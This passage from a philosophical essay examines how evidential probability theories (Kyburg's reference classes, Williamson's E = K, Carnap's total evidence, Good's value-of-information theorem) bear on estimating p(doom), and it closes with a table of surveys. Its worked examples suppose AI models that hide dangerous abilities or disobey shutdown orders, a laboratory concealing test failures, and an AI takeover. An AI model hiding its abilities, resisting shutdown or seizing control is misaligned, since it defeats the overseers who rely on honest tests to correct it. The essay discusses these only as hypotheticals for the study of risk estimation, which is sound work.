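Later work supports the distinction between repeated and single cases. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, argue that the problem becomes easier when someone makes many predictions at once, though statistics alone cannot solve it for an individual case. If two banks' models disagree about thousands of borrowers, for example, the banks can see how many repay, but nobody can check forecasts of human extinction against many outcomes.

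If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that there is no suitable class, then Kyburg's theory gives the interval [0, 1], which favours neither people who expect safety nor people who expect doom. Yet they also say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. A reader commented on the essay that people who cannot estimate the risk cannot be confident about the effects of restrictions either. The essay's nearest answer is that the burden of proof falls on those who want to limit freedom, but that is a principle about what governments may do, and someone could accept it while thinking that catastrophe is quite likely.

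Another reader pointed out that we can estimate how often asteroids would hit the Earth if nobody tried to deflect them, but we have no such baseline for AI, because making a system do what people want is part of making a product that sells. The reference class of past technologies also lacks this baseline. If few of them caused disasters, that is partly because people worked to make them safe, so a low frequency of disasters is a poor reason to stop taking precautions.

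### Objections to Kyburg's method

Kyburg's rules are for choosing a reference class from a list of candidates, but they do not determine which classes are on the list. As Peden explains, Kyburg and Teng allow classes formed with "and" but not those formed with "or". If "chemical element" and "laboratory sample" are on the list, then so is "chemical element and laboratory sample", but "chemical element or laboratory sample" needs separate approval. Without some such restriction, one could put the arrival of advanced AI in a class with the events that wiped out each species of dinosaur, and so get a frequency of extinction close to 100%. The reasons for choosing the list come from outside the theory, so Kyburg is left with much the same difficulty that Carnap had with "grue".

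K must also contain the statement that the case belongs to the reference class, and much of the argument about AI is over such statements. A sceptic who regards AI as a tool will not accept that its arrival is the arrival of a competitor. Ben accepts this statement. Both apply the rules correctly, but with the invented figures she is left with only the class of new technologies and gets [0, 0.02], while he gets [0, 0.6].

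Kyburg held that a person may accept a statement if its probability, relative to statements that she accepts on a stricter standard, is high enough, say 0.95. He discovered that this rule leads to a paradox. In a fair lottery with a thousand tickets and one winner, each ticket has a probability of 0.999 of losing, so she may accept, for each ticket, that it will lose. Together, these statements imply that no ticket will win, which she knows to be false. Kyburg replied that accepting several statements one by one does not commit anyone to accepting all of them together. This is reasonable, since the author of a long book can stand by every sentence in it and still expect a mistake somewhere.

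The rule causes more trouble with small risks. Once Ann accepts on the 0.95 standard that at most 2% of new technologies end their makers' species, her calculation ignores the possibility that this is false. The probability of that may be as high as 5%, which is more than the risk she is trying to estimate. Nick Bostrom, whom Narayanan and Kapoor quote, makes a similar point about low-probability catastrophes, where the chance that the assessment is wrong often matters most. Kyburg allowed the standard to rise with the stakes. A random sample of 149 technologies, all harmless, gives an interval of [0, 0.02] on the 0.95 standard and [0, 0.045] on a standard of 0.999. Raising the standard is an improvement, but someone has to decide how strict to be, and here that decision more than doubles the upper limit.

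Isaac Levi objected that Kyburg's rules can conflict with conditionalizing. Suppose Ann knows that exactly 90% of AI models obey shutdown orders. The next model comes from a laboratory, and she knows only that between 90% and 99% of that laboratory's models obey. The intervals do not conflict, so the precision rule gives a probability of exactly 0.9 that the model will obey. If she later learns the laboratory's exact figure and it is higher than 90%, the specificity rule will require her to adopt it. But if she conditionalizes, her present probability must equal the average of the values she might move to, weighted by how probable she thinks each one is. Since none of these values is below 0.9, their average can be 0.9 only if she is already certain that the laboratory's figure is 90%, and she has no evidence for that.

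Kyburg accepted that his rules depart from conditionalizing and denied that conditionalizing is always required. The two methods agree when known frequencies supply the priors, but otherwise conditionalizing needs priors that no known frequency supports. Peden imagines a detective who knows that at least two in ten of the guests at a dinner party were involved in the host's murder, and nothing else that bears on any particular guest. Kyburg's interval for the probability that a given guest was involved is [0.2, 1]. A Bayesian detective may say 0.8, but her evidence gives her no reason to choose that number over 0.3. Kyburg also proved that his intervals are coherent at any one time, in the sense that for any finite set of claims, some ordinary probability function gives each claim a value within its interval.

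Ann's position is still uncomfortable, because she knows that learning the laboratory's figure could only raise her probability, yet she does not raise it now. We cannot fix this with a rule that always prefers the narrower class. Such a rule would favor the laboratory's interval, [0.9, 0.99], over her current one, but it would favor the class containing only the next model over both, and every probability about a single case would be [0, 1]. Kyburg needed the rule of precision to prevent this, so simply dropping that rule does not answer Levi's objection.

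Decision-makers may object that [0, 0.6] is too wide to help them. Kyburg would rule out an action only if its highest expected value were below the lowest expected value of some alternative, which will seldom happen with an interval this wide. He replied that the width reflects the evidence and that choosing a number within the interval adds no information. The method gives narrower intervals for questions with many cases to count, such as how often new models disobey shutdown orders in tests.

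## Williamson's view: probability given what one knows

Kyburg's K contains every statement a person accepts, and some of those may be false. The Oxford philosopher Timothy Williamson, in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), replaced acceptance with knowledge. He holds that a person's evidence is exactly what she knows, which he abbreviates to E = K. The probability of a hypothesis h for her is then

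P(h | K),

where K is now the conjunction of everything she knows, and P is a prior that does not vary from person to person. This knowledge-relative probability doesn't require a known frequency, so it can exist even for an event as unusual as an AI catastrophe. But it does require a prior, which Kyburg had tried to do without.

### Why only knowledge counts

In *E = K, but what about R?*, a later defence of the view, Williamson starts from what people use evidence for. They reject hypotheses that are inconsistent with it, look for the hypothesis that best explains it, and calculate how probable a hypothesis is given it. All of these uses require evidence to be true, since false evidence could be inconsistent with a true hypothesis. The person must also have access to the evidence, and Williamson thinks the relevant kind of access is knowledge.

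He argued in the book that a justified true belief is not enough to make something part of your evidence. Suppose you have watched someone draw a long series of red balls from a bag, putting each one back before the next draw. She has now drawn another ball, which you haven't seen. You infer that it is red, and you are right, but you don't know that it is red. The hypothesis that this ball is black is improbable, but it still seems consistent with your evidence. If your justified true beliefs were part of your evidence, the hypothesis would be inconsistent with it.

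Evidence in this sense can mislead. When someone skilfully frames an innocent woman, everything the police know about the fingerprints and witnesses may be true and yet make her guilt very probable. But how things seem to a person does not determine what their evidence is. Williamson mentions Holocaust deniers, whose beliefs may be perfectly consistent but whose claim is improbable even on their own evidence. He would presumably take the same view of someone who had a coherent p(doom) but ignored most of what they knew about AI.

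### A prior that is nobody's credence

Williamson describes P as measuring "something like the intrinsic plausibility of hypotheses prior to investigation". He does not think P is logical in Carnap's sense, because no rule about the form of sentences can distinguish "green" from "grue". He also sees no need to define it operationally, for example in terms of bets. He points out that people reason successfully about what is possible, although "possible" is vague and nobody can define it by the form of sentences. He thinks probability is in much the same position, and that it is sometimes best to theorise with a vague but powerful notion and let it become clearer with use.

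P is not anyone's actual credence either, since people can be irrationally certain of things. Williamson argues that it is not the credence of a perfectly rational person, and Eder reconstructs his argument in detail in *Evidential Probabilities and Credences*. Let a be a logical truth so complicated that, on our evidence, probably nobody is very confident of it. Let b be the claim that nobody is very confident of a. Then b is highly probable on our evidence. Because a is a logical truth, "a and b" is true in exactly the same cases as b, so it is just as probable. But a perfectly rational person could not be very confident of "a and b". She would be confident of a, and would know that she was, so her evidence would be different from ours. Williamson concludes that there is no such thing as the credence a perfectly rational being with our evidence would have.

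The difference in evidence could matter for p(doom). A flawless reasoner who knew she was one would know that a mind far more capable than ours can exist, which is one point of disagreement about AI.

Eder replies that "nobody" is ambiguous. If it means "no human being", an ideal reasoner who isn't human can be confident of both a and b without absurdity. If it includes ideal reasoners, it is unclear how our evidence about human beings could make b probable. She also offers an interpretation that doesn't mention ideal reasoners. On this interpretation, the evidential probability of a claim given some evidence is the credence a person ought to have in the claim if that evidence is all she has. "Ought" here describes how things would ideally be, so it doesn't matter that nobody can meet the standard. Williamson's argument would then show only that our evidence is evidence we ideally would not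 have.

For readers who don't want to accept this, Eder suggests keeping evidential probability separate from credence and requiring only that a person not have a credence that differs from the evidential probability. Someone with no credence would comply. In the case of p(doom), a person could then decline to give a number if she can't tell what her evidence supports. Eder's proposals seem to show that evidential probability and ideal credence can be closely connected despite Williamson's argument. They don't show which explains the other. The philosopher Nevin Climenhaga argues against the usual assumption that "probability" in the theory of knowledge refers to credences.

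### False reports and repeated ones

Since K entails each thing a person knows, everything she knows has probability 1 for her. K cannot include anything false. In *The Content of Legal Evidence* (2025), Williamson imagines a witness who falsely testifies that a Mr Brown spent the night with her. The court's evidence includes the fact that she gave this testimony, but not the claim that Mr Brown spent the night with her.

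Suppose a laboratory reports that its new model has never disobeyed a shutdown order. Ben starts with a 40% probability of AI catastrophe and thinks such a record would be four times as probable if no catastrophe is coming as if one is. He believes the report, so his odds of catastrophe fall from 2:3 to 2:12, or about 14%. If the report is true and Ben knows from reading it that the model has always obeyed, 14% is right. But suppose the laboratory has hidden several failures. Ben's evidence is then only that it issued a clean report, which a laboratory might do almost as readily in either case. If such a report is 0.9 times as probable when a catastrophe is coming as when one isn't, his evidence supports a probability of 37.5%. Ben could not tell the two cases apart and would say 14% in both, but in the second he would be wrong about the probability his own evidence supports.

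It seems harsh to call Ben unreasonable, and the philosopher Thomas Kelly raises a similar objection. If someone hallucinates a bloodstained knife and believes there is blood on it, her belief is surely better than one formed on a whim, even if she knows nothing that supports it. Williamson replies that we can assess how a person forms beliefs separately from how well her evidence supports them. Trusting one's eyes is a good habit, though it occasionally produces unsupported beliefs, and the same may be true of trusting published reports.

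People can also be at fault when their beliefs fit their evidence. An employer who reads only the men's applications carefully may know everything he believes about the candidates, and his evidence may favour a man, but he is at fault for not seeking more knowledge when the decision was important. Similarly, someone who read only the work of people who agreed with her about AI could give exactly the p(doom) that her evidence supported and still deserve criticism.

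In recent work, Williamson argues that two sentences have the same content, and so report the same evidence, if they are true in exactly the same possible circumstances, however different they sound. He holds this partly because probability theory already treats claims as sets of possible outcomes. Jurors who don't know that Dr Jekyll is Mr Hyde may therefore hear the same evidence twice and think they have learned something new.

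The same could happen with AI models, which companies sometimes test in public under code names. Ann reads that a model with a code name hid a dangerous ability, and later reads about the same episode under the model's public name. If she multiplies her odds by four each time, her probability rises from 2% to about 25%. But the second time, she learned only that another outlet had run the story, so she should have stopped at about 7.5%.

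On this view, every mathematical truth also has a probability of 1, even one that nobody has worked out, like the millionth digit of π in the earlier example. So if someone knew all the numbers in a neural network and the exact text fed into it, the network's actual output would have a probability of 1 on their evidence, assuming the process involved no randomness.

### The unmarked clock

Williamson had already argued in *Knowledge and Its Limits* that a person can know something without knowing that she knows it. In *Very Improbable Knowing* (2013), he shows that she can know it even when it is very improbable, on her evidence, that she does. Suppose you are looking from a distance at a clock with one hand and no marks on its face. The hand can point to any second in a twelve-hour period, and you can judge its position to within five minutes. The time is exactly 4:00:00, so the most you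 know is that it is between 3:55:00 and 4:05:00. Call this claim T.

If the time were 4:00:01, the most you would know is that it was between 3:55:01 and 4:05:01, so you would not know T. Nor would you know T at any other second except 4:00:00. What you know is compatible with 601 different seconds, and you know T at only one of them. If the prior treats all the seconds alike, the probability on your evidence that you know T is therefore 1/601, or about 0.2%. T itself has probability 1, because you know it. In general, if you can judge the position to within h steps, the probability that you know T is 1/(2h + 1), which we can make as small as we like by dividing the clock face more finely.

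Stricter standards for knowledge don't help, because they make h larger. Separating evidence from knowledge doesn't help either, as long as the evidence still leaves some range of positions open. If you are also unsure how good your eyesight is, the probability may be higher, but on Williamson's assumptions it is still no more than ½. The result depends on rejecting the principle that whoever knows something knows that she knows it, which Robert Stalnaker and some other philosophers accept. *Knowledge from Probability* (2021), which defines knowledge in terms of evidence and probability instead of the other way round, gives one definition for Stalnaker's followers and another for Williamson's.

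In a similar model, someone can be unsure of her own p(doom). Suppose a researcher can judge an AI system's capability to within five levels, all levels have the same prior probability, and a system at level 54 or above will cause a catastrophe.

| True level | What the researcher would know | Probability of catastrophe on her evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | It is between 40 and 50 | 0% |
| 50 | It is between 45 and 55 | 18% |
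| 55 | It is between 50 and 60 | 64% |

If the true level is 50, her evidence supports a probability of 2/11, or 18%. But for all she knows, the level is anywhere from 45 to 55 and her evidence supports a probability anywhere from 0% to 64%. If an oracle told her that her evidence supported exactly 2/11, she could infer that the level was 50 and that there would be no catastrophe. Williamson proves that whenever people can know something without knowing that they know it, there are cases like this, in which learning what probability their evidence supports should make them adopt a different one.

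The model also raises a problem about action. Suppose a laboratory should release a system if and only if it knows that the system is safe. It does know this, but its evidence makes it almost certain that it doesn't. Williamson discusses a case with the same structure and says that the agent should act, though she would have a good excuse for not acting. His answer follows from how he describes the case. But the laboratory's rule would be a poor one for releasing AI systems, because a laboratory that merely thought it knew would also release its system, and regulators need a standard that people can check.

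*Updating for Externalists*, a set of lecture slides, explains a related objection by the philosopher Bernhard Salow. Suppose a system is weak, middling or strong, each with a prior probability of 1/3, and a quick test lets us distinguish weak from strong but not either of them from middling. If the system is weak, we learn that it is not strong, and if it is strong, we learn that it is not weak. In both cases, the probability that it is middling rises to 1/2. If it is middling, we learn nothing, and the probability stays at 1/3. So a company that wanted to believe its system was middling could run the test knowing that the result would never lower the probability of this, and would raise it exactly when the system was not middling.

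Salow concludes that we should reject any view on which people can't always tell what their evidence is. Williamson thinks every serious view has this problem, since people can also be wrong about their own experiences. He finds it easier to judge his surroundings than his inner life. Williamson may be right, but Salow's example is still a reason not to let people choose their own tests.

### Whether "scaling will continue" is evidence

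Many arguments about AI rely on the claim that models will keep becoming more capable as companies train larger ones on more data with more computing power. On Williamson's view, this claim is evidence for someone only if she knows it to be true.

He does allow that people can gain such knowledge by induction. Jeffrey Dunn objected by asking how a conclusion that the evidence made only 90% probable could later have probability 1. In *Knowledge-First Inferential Evidence*, Williamson replies that the person has since come to know the conclusion. Someone who sees white smoke rising from the Sistine Chapel may at first have evidence that makes it 90% probable that there is a new pope. She then accepts that there is one, and if conditions are favourable, she knows it. If a Swiss Guard had lit the fire during the voting, she would have believed the same thing without knowing it.

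Suppose that Ben's p(doom) should be 40% if scaling continues until 2035 and 2% if it does not. If continued scaling has an initial probability of ½, his p(doom) should be 21%. Learning that past models improved steadily raises the probability of continued scaling to 0.9 and his p(doom) to about 36%. If he then comes to know that scaling will continue, his p(doom) should be 40%. But if scaling is going to stop in 2030, he never knew that it would continue until 2035, and his evidence today supports only about 36%, however confident he feels.

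Weatherson, in *Probability and Scepticism*, objects that including everything we know about the future stretches the concept of evidence "to breaking point". The objection has some force here, because a person's evidence now would depend on what happens in 2030. Knowledge of ordinary plans is also a problem. If Ann knows that she will have dinner with her sister tonight, the probability on her evidence that AI kills everyone this afternoon is exactly 0. If she also knows that she will retire in 2045, the probability that AI kills everyone before then is 0 too.

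Williamson need not agree that Ann knows the second. In *Probability and Danger* (2009), he argues that knowledge requires safety from error, which depends on what could easily have happened and not on how small the chance of error is. If an AI catastrophe before 2045 could easily happen, Ann doesn't know when she will retire. But then we must decide how real the danger is before we can work out whether she knows this, and she wanted a p(doom) to help her judge the danger.

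Andrew Bacon derives stranger results in *Giving Your Knowledge Half a Chance*. In his example, a thousand fair coins on different planets will be flipped tomorrow, and none can affect another. Bacon argues that you know they won't all land heads, or at least know things that imply it, because otherwise you would know very little about the future. But then the coins are not independent given what you know. With only three coins, for instance, ruling out three heads leaves seven equally probable sequences, and if the first two coins land heads, the third is certain to land tails.

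With some further assumptions about how knowledge changes as the results come in, Bacon argues that if a coin will land tails, the probability that it will, given what you know, is already almost 1. The reason is similar to the one in the clock model. If the sequences you can't rule out are those that differ from the real one in at most 50 places, each coin has a probability of at least 95% of landing the way it will land. Yet nobody who knew only that the coins were fair should bet on any of them at those odds.

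Bacon accepts that these probabilities exist but questions whether they tell us how confident to be. For p(doom), the simplest response is to count only knowledge of the past and present as evidence. This gives up E = K as Williamson stated it, but that makes little difference to the debate about AI, because people who disagree about whether scaling will continue can still argue about how strongly the record so far suggests that it will, and neither side can treat its forecast as a known fact.

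### Evidence and the definition of catastrophe

The definition of "doom" can also involve evidential probabilities. Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers defining an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. Expected value is an average weighted by probability, and Greaves prefers to use the probabilities supported by the evidence the person judging has at the time. She holds that there is a fact about what these probabilities are, though limited creatures like us may find it hard to discover. This definition doesn't depend on E = K.

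An event C is then an existential catastrophe if

E(V, p) − E(V, p_C) > α × [E(V, p) − E(V, p_X)].

Here V is the value of the future, p is the judge's evidential probability, X is immediate and painless human extinction, and α is a large fraction such as 90%. The subscripts mark the probabilities we get by supposing that C or X happens.

Whether an event counts as a catastrophe can depend on what "supposing" it means. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that has used AI to make its rule permanent, though only its inner circle knows this. Say that permanent rule has a probability of 10% on everyone else's evidence, and that the future is worth 100 if the rule is not permanent and 0 if it is, the same as after extinction. The expected value of the future is then 90. Conditionalizing on people discovering the truth lowers it to 0, so the discovery counts as a catastrophe. This seems wrong, because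 the discovery only reveals a disaster that has already happened. Greaves therefore prefers to ask what the discovery would cause. It would not make the dictatorship permanent, so the expected value stays at 90.

On this definition, two people could be certain that AI will replace humanity and still disagree about whether that would be an existential catastrophe. Greaves notes that human extinction need not be one if the AI goes on to create large numbers of beings with very good lives. If Ann's evidence makes such a future 60% probable after a takeover, and Ben's makes it 5% probable, the takeover might destroy 40% of the expected value on her evidence and 95% on his. If α is 90%, only Ben would call the takeover an existential catastrophe.

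### Who says what the prior is?

In a 2004 discussion of Williamson's book, the philosopher James Joyce doubted that evidential probabilities exist and argued that evidence can support a hypothesis in more than one sense. For example, the news that a model had hidden a dangerous ability multiplied Ann's and Ben's odds of catastrophe by the same factor, but only Ben's odds then made catastrophe probable.

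Williamson can grant all of this, because he needs only P(h | K) and can define the other senses in terms of it. Joyce's more serious doubt is whether there is one correct function P. Bacon points out that probability given one's knowledge makes sense even if many priors are acceptable.

Suppose that Ann and Ben know the same things, and agree that this knowledge multiplies the odds of catastrophe by ten. Ann's 2% is right if the prior probability was about 0.2%, and Ben's 40% if it was about 6%. To decide between them, we would have to judge how plausible an AI catastrophe is before any investigation, without knowing even that computers or people exist. Probably no one has an intuition about this, and the rules for choosing a prior, such as indifference and simplicity, give conflicting answers. Williamson also allows intrinsic plausibility to vary with context, so Ann and Ben might be talking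 about different priors.

His comparison with possibility is a partial answer. People can recognise clear cases of intrinsic plausibility, just as they can with possibility. But the prior probability of an AI catastrophe isn't a clear case, so we cannot use the comparison to decide whether to start at 0.2% or 6%.

Ann and Ben can make more progress on K. Ann can ask whether Ben knows that the laboratory's report was true, or that scaling will continue, and Ben has to remove anything he doesn't know from his evidence. Removing the false report changed the right answer from 14% to 37.5% without any revision to the prior.

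## The requirement of total evidence and the unstated evidence behind published figures

When Ben trusted the laboratory's false report, he treated something he didn't know as evidence. People also make the opposite mistake of leaving out things they know. Under Carnap's requirement of total evidence, a probability can guide a person's beliefs or actions only if it is relative to all the relevant evidence she has. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Carnap placed this requirement in the methodology of induction, not in inductive logic itself. The logic gives a value of c(h, e) for every e, but a person still has to know which e to use.

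*Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence* (Suppes 1966) gives the standard example of what goes wrong when an inference leaves out relevant evidence. Jones is between 50 and 60, and people of that age have, say, an 80% chance of living another fifteen years. He is also between 55 and 65, and people of that age have a 70% chance. Both premises are true, but they seem to give Jones two different chances. Together, they imply that he is between 55 and 60. If the chance falls steadily with age, his chance given both premises is between 70% and 80%.

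Leaving out evidence distorts a probability more when the omitted evidence all points the same way. Suppose Ann, still at 2%, has ten independent reports, all of them true. Five are alarming, each twice as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not, and five are reassuring to the same degree. If she uses all ten, her probability stays at 2%. If she does the arithmetic correctly but uses only the alarming five, her odds rise by a factor of 32, from 1:49 to 32:49, and she arrives at about 40%, which is Ben's figure. If she does the same with only the reassuring five, she arrives at about 0.06%.

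How she got the reports is also evidence. If a campaign group sent her the five alarming ones, and would have found five like them whether or not a catastrophe was coming, receiving them should barely change her estimate of the risk.

Suppes distrusted the requirement. Weather forecasters give probabilities without listing their evidence, and a friend of Jones knows far more about him than she could write down. Deductive logic has no such requirement, so it looked to Suppes like an extra principle that philosophers had added to save inductive logic from contradiction. He instead distinguished a person's probabilities before and after she learns something. Let P be her probabilities before she learns anything about Jones's age. The statement P(h | e) = 0.8 describes those old probabilities. Once she learns e, she has new probabilities, and h itself has probability 0.8 only in the new ones.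 Someone who learned only that Jones is between 50 and 60 would have different new probabilities from someone who learned only that he is between 55 and 65, and neither would contradict herself.

This removes the contradiction, but the rule for updating probabilities still includes the requirement. A person who conditionalizes on e must have learned e and nothing stronger. If she has also learned that Jones is over 55, she must conditionalize on that as well.

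### Ayer's challenge and Good's answer

In 1957 the British philosopher A. J. Ayer argued that a believer in logical probability could not explain why anyone should meet the requirement of total evidence. Torsell (2024) sets out Ayer's example in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. Let h be the claim that a racehorse called Eclipse will win, e₁ the claim that the champion jockey will ride Eclipse, and e₂ everything else we know that bears on the race. On the logical view, the values of P(h | e₁) and P(h | e₁ and e₂) both follow from the meanings of the statements. The claims that state these values are both necessary truths and neither is more correct than the other, yet anyone about to place a bet would use the second.

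Broad had raised the same difficulty with his poisoned man, and before that in a 1914 book. Keynes found a closely related question "highly perplexing". The difficulty applies directly to p(doom). If Keynes was right, the research published by 2015 gives an AI catastrophe one probability, the research published by 2026 gives it another, and neither of these facts changes over time, so someone who still uses the 2015 figure has made no mistake in logic.

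The British statistician I. J. Good replied in a three-page note in 1967. Suppose you have to choose one of several acts Aⱼ, whose value depends on which of several hypotheses Hᵢ is true. Let uᵢⱼ be the utility of Aⱼ if Hᵢ is true. Before you choose, you may make a free observation, which will have exactly one of the results Eₖ. For each act and each result, define

Vⱼₖ = Σᵢ P(Hᵢ and Eₖ) uᵢⱼ.

This is the part of the expected utility of Aⱼ that comes from cases in which the result is Eₖ. Adding these parts over all the results gives the whole expected utility of the act. So if you choose without looking, you can expect

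maxⱼ Σₖ Vⱼₖ.

If you look first, you can choose a different act after each result. After Eₖ you will choose the act with the largest Vⱼₖ, so before looking you can expect

Σₖ maxⱼ Vⱼₖ.

The second quantity is never smaller than the first. After each result, the best act does at least as well as the act you would have chosen without looking, so the total over all the results is at least as large too. The two quantities are equal only if a single act is best whatever the result.

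Suppose a laboratory thinks there is a 10% probability that its new system is dangerous. Releasing the system has a utility of 10 if it is safe and −50 if it is dangerous, and holding it back has a utility of 0. A free test flags 80% of dangerous systems but also 10% of safe ones.

| Test result | Probability | Contribution from releasing | Contribution from holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 0.17 | 0.09 × 10 − 0.08 × 50 = −3.1 | 0 |
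| No flag | 0.83 | 0.81 × 10 − 0.02 × 50 = 7.1 | 0 |

Without the test, the laboratory should release the system, for an expected value of 7.1 − 3.1 = 4. With the test, it will release the system only if the test raises no flag, which increases the expected value to 7.1. If the loss from releasing a dangerous system were only 10, the laboratory would release the system even after a flag, and the test would be worth nothing.

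Ayer had asked about evidence people already have, whereas Good's proof is about whether to collect more. Good answered that a person's existing evidence is a kind of record, and that consulting it is itself an observation. As long as this takes practically no time or effort, the whole record is worth consulting.

Others had reached similar results before him. Ramsey proved one in a two-page note that the philosopher Brian Skyrms found in a Cambridge archive in 1986, and Savage proved another in 1954. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931. If someone draws a card from a full pack, the probability that it is a court card (a jack, queen or king) is 3/13. But if the card has a mark on the back, and only a fifth of marked cards are court cards, we prefer to say 1/5. Hosiasson compared two bettors over a series of bets, one with more information than the other.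 If their probabilities match the actual frequencies, the better-informed bettor will win at least as much as the other. Without that assumption, she can only expect to. Nobody can check the assumption for AI catastrophes, so only the second, weaker result is useful for p(doom).

Good's result also concerns only what someone can expect given her own probabilities. The laboratory calculates the value of the test from its own probabilities, and the test may still give the wrong result. There is a 9% probability that the test will flag a safe system and the laboratory will lose the benefits of releasing it.

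Torsell notes that the proof belongs to Savage's theory, in which probabilities are personal credences, while Ayer's target was logical probability. But the mathematics is the same for any function that obeys the probability axioms. A Keynesian can therefore say that every smaller body of evidence supports consulting a larger one, if this is free, and that no body of evidence supports going back to a smaller one. This seems to answer Ayer, because it gives the bettor the practical reason he needed for using the probability based on the larger body of evidence. P(h | e₁) is still correct as a statement of logic.

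The proof also covers people who give a p(doom) without being about to act on it, as most do, because announcing a number is itself an act. Suppose the laboratory only wants its announced probability of danger to be accurate, and its penalty is the square of the difference between that number and the truth (1 if the system is dangerous, 0 if it is safe). Without the test, its best announcement is 10%, with an expected penalty of 0.09. With the test, it will announce 47% after a flag and 2.4% otherwise, and the expected penalty falls to about 0.062.

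### When free evidence does harm

The proof assumes that the person will conditionalise on what she learns and then maximise expected utility, that looking doesn't change what the acts are worth, and that exactly one of the possible findings is true. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes cases in which such assumptions fail. Someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography may prefer not to read a summary of the novel's plot first, because knowing who the villain is would spoil the book. In some AI research, too, finding out changes what the acts are worth. If a laboratory tests whether its model can design a lethal virus by getting it to do so, and the model succeeds, the laboratory then has a design that somebody could steal.

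The last assumption fails in Salow's example, where a quick test raises the probability that a system is middling from 1/3 to 1/2 exactly when the system is not middling. Suppose we can take a bet that pays £3 if the system is middling and loses £2 if it is not. Without the test, we should refuse. If we take the test, we accept the bet only when the system is weak or strong, so we lose £2 whenever we accept. Anyone who accepts Williamson's view of evidence therefore can't rely on Good's theorem in general.

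For p(doom), the time needed to gather evidence matters more than any of these exceptions, since reading everything relevant to AI risk would take years. Good's theorem doesn't imply that Ann should read it all, but it does give her a reason not to ignore what she has already read.

### Evidence that nobody can put into words

Carnap's requirement also assumes that a person's evidence consists of propositions. Jeffrey doubts this in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*. He writes that the senses "are not telegraph lines" that send us sentences to conditionalize on. He takes an example from the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell. You are about to hear a recording of Shakespeare. You know the reader is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud, and you think the two about equally probable. As soon as you hear the voice, you are 90% sure it is Gielgud. Something definite about the sound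 justified the change, but you can't describe it in a sentence you are certain of, and you wouldn't recognise such a sentence if someone else wrote it down.

Jeffrey's alternative needs no certain evidence. If an experience changes your probabilities for a set of exclusive possibilities E₁, E₂ and so on, which cover every case, and leaves unchanged how probable h is given each of them, then your new probability for h is

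P_new(h) = Σₖ P_new(Eₖ) × P_old(h | Eₖ).

Suppose Ann reads the transcript of a safety test in which a model failed a task it had passed before. Her p(doom) would be 7.5% if she knew the model was hiding its ability and 1.5% if she knew it was merely confused. After reading the transcript, she is 70% sure that the model was hiding its ability, though she can't say which phrases gave her this impression. Her new p(doom) is 0.7 × 7.5% + 0.3 × 1.5%, or 5.7%.

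The requirement of total evidence is hard to apply here. Jeffrey calls one of his conditions for ordinary conditionalizing "the ghost of the defunct condition of total evidence", because he thinks there is often no sentence that sums up everything a person has learned. Keynes or Williamson could reply that Ann did learn a proposition, namely that the transcript read like *that*, even though she can't express it in other words. This reply may save the probability relation, which needs only a proposition, not a description of one, but it doesn't help anyone check Ann's 5.7%. Similarly, an engineer who has worked with models for ten years may feel that they are getting harder to control. That feeling may well be a response to good evidence, but readers can't see the evidence and can only decide how far to trust the engineer.

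### Whose evidence?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Carnap's e is the total relevant evidence available to a scientist "or her scientific community". The evidence available to a scientist can be very different from the evidence available to her community. AI companies test models for months before anyone outside can use them, and they don't publish everything they find.

Suppose a company discovers that an unreleased model has hidden a dangerous ability, and keeps the discovery secret. Ben's sister works there, and she and Ann both used to put the probability of catastrophe at 2%. The discovery raises the sister's figure to about 7.5%, while Ann, who has only public information, stays at 2%. Each is right on her own evidence, but a government deciding whether to regulate the company would want the sister's figure, for the reason Good gave.

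The sister could tell the government "7.5%" without revealing what she had discovered. If the officials knew that she had started from the same prior as they had, and trusted her reasoning, they could adopt her number. But they usually wouldn't know her prior or whether to trust her reasoning. For all they knew, 7.5% might come from a prior of 2% and a secret discovery, or from a more pessimistic prior and no discovery.

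A company's decision not to release a model is evidence for outsiders. In its survey of May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds. Forecasters who expected an early restriction cited Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model as evidence that AI was already dangerously capable. They were inferring the model's abilities from the company's behaviour, while people at the company could also use any test results it had not published. Forecasters who expected a later restriction argued that voluntary restraint by companies takes the place of government action.

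Benenson's body of evidence is much larger, consisting of all the statistics that humanity could in principle collect at the time. As Peden explains, an individual can only estimate a probability of this kind from the part of the evidence that she has. We can adopt this idea about whose evidence counts without accepting that all evidence consists of statistics. One attraction of the idea is that there would be a single body of evidence for everyone at any given time, so Ann and Ben could no longer both be right by knowing different things.

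But humanity could in principle learn a great deal about AI that nobody has yet tried to find out, for example by running every known safety test on every existing model. The probability of catastrophe given those results might be far from any figure people give today, and nobody could calculate it without running the tests. Benenson's proposal therefore gives p(doom) a fixed meaning but makes its value unknown. The proposal is a reasonable account of what a research programme is trying to discover, but it describes poorly what someone can report now.

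A person who has to act can use only the evidence she has. Someone who publishes a figure for others to use can also choose which evidence to base it on. The public evidence seems the best standard, with a note of any private evidence that changed the answer, because readers can then compare the figure with their own judgement of the same material.

### Surveys and forecasting tournaments

Few published figures meet this standard. The best known come from surveys, and they differ in what they asked as well as whom.

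*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a tournament, held from June to October 2022, that asked superforecasters and experts on several kinds of global risk to predict catastrophes from nuclear weapons, disease and AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* surveyed 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023. Besides the two questions whose median answers were 5% and 10%, it asked a third that was limited to the next hundred years. The newest figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute in 2026.

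| Survey | Respondents | Event | Conditions | Median | Reasons published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022 | 88 superforecasters | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100 | None | 0.38% | Yes |
| Tournament, 2022 | 29 AI experts | Same | None | 3% | Yes |
| *Thousands of AI Authors*, 2023 | 655 AI researchers | AI causes extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment within 100 years | None | 5% | No |
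| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI experts | AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period by 2100 | Slow AI progress to 2030 | 2% | In summary |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI experts | Same | Rapid AI progress to 2030 | 10% | In summary |

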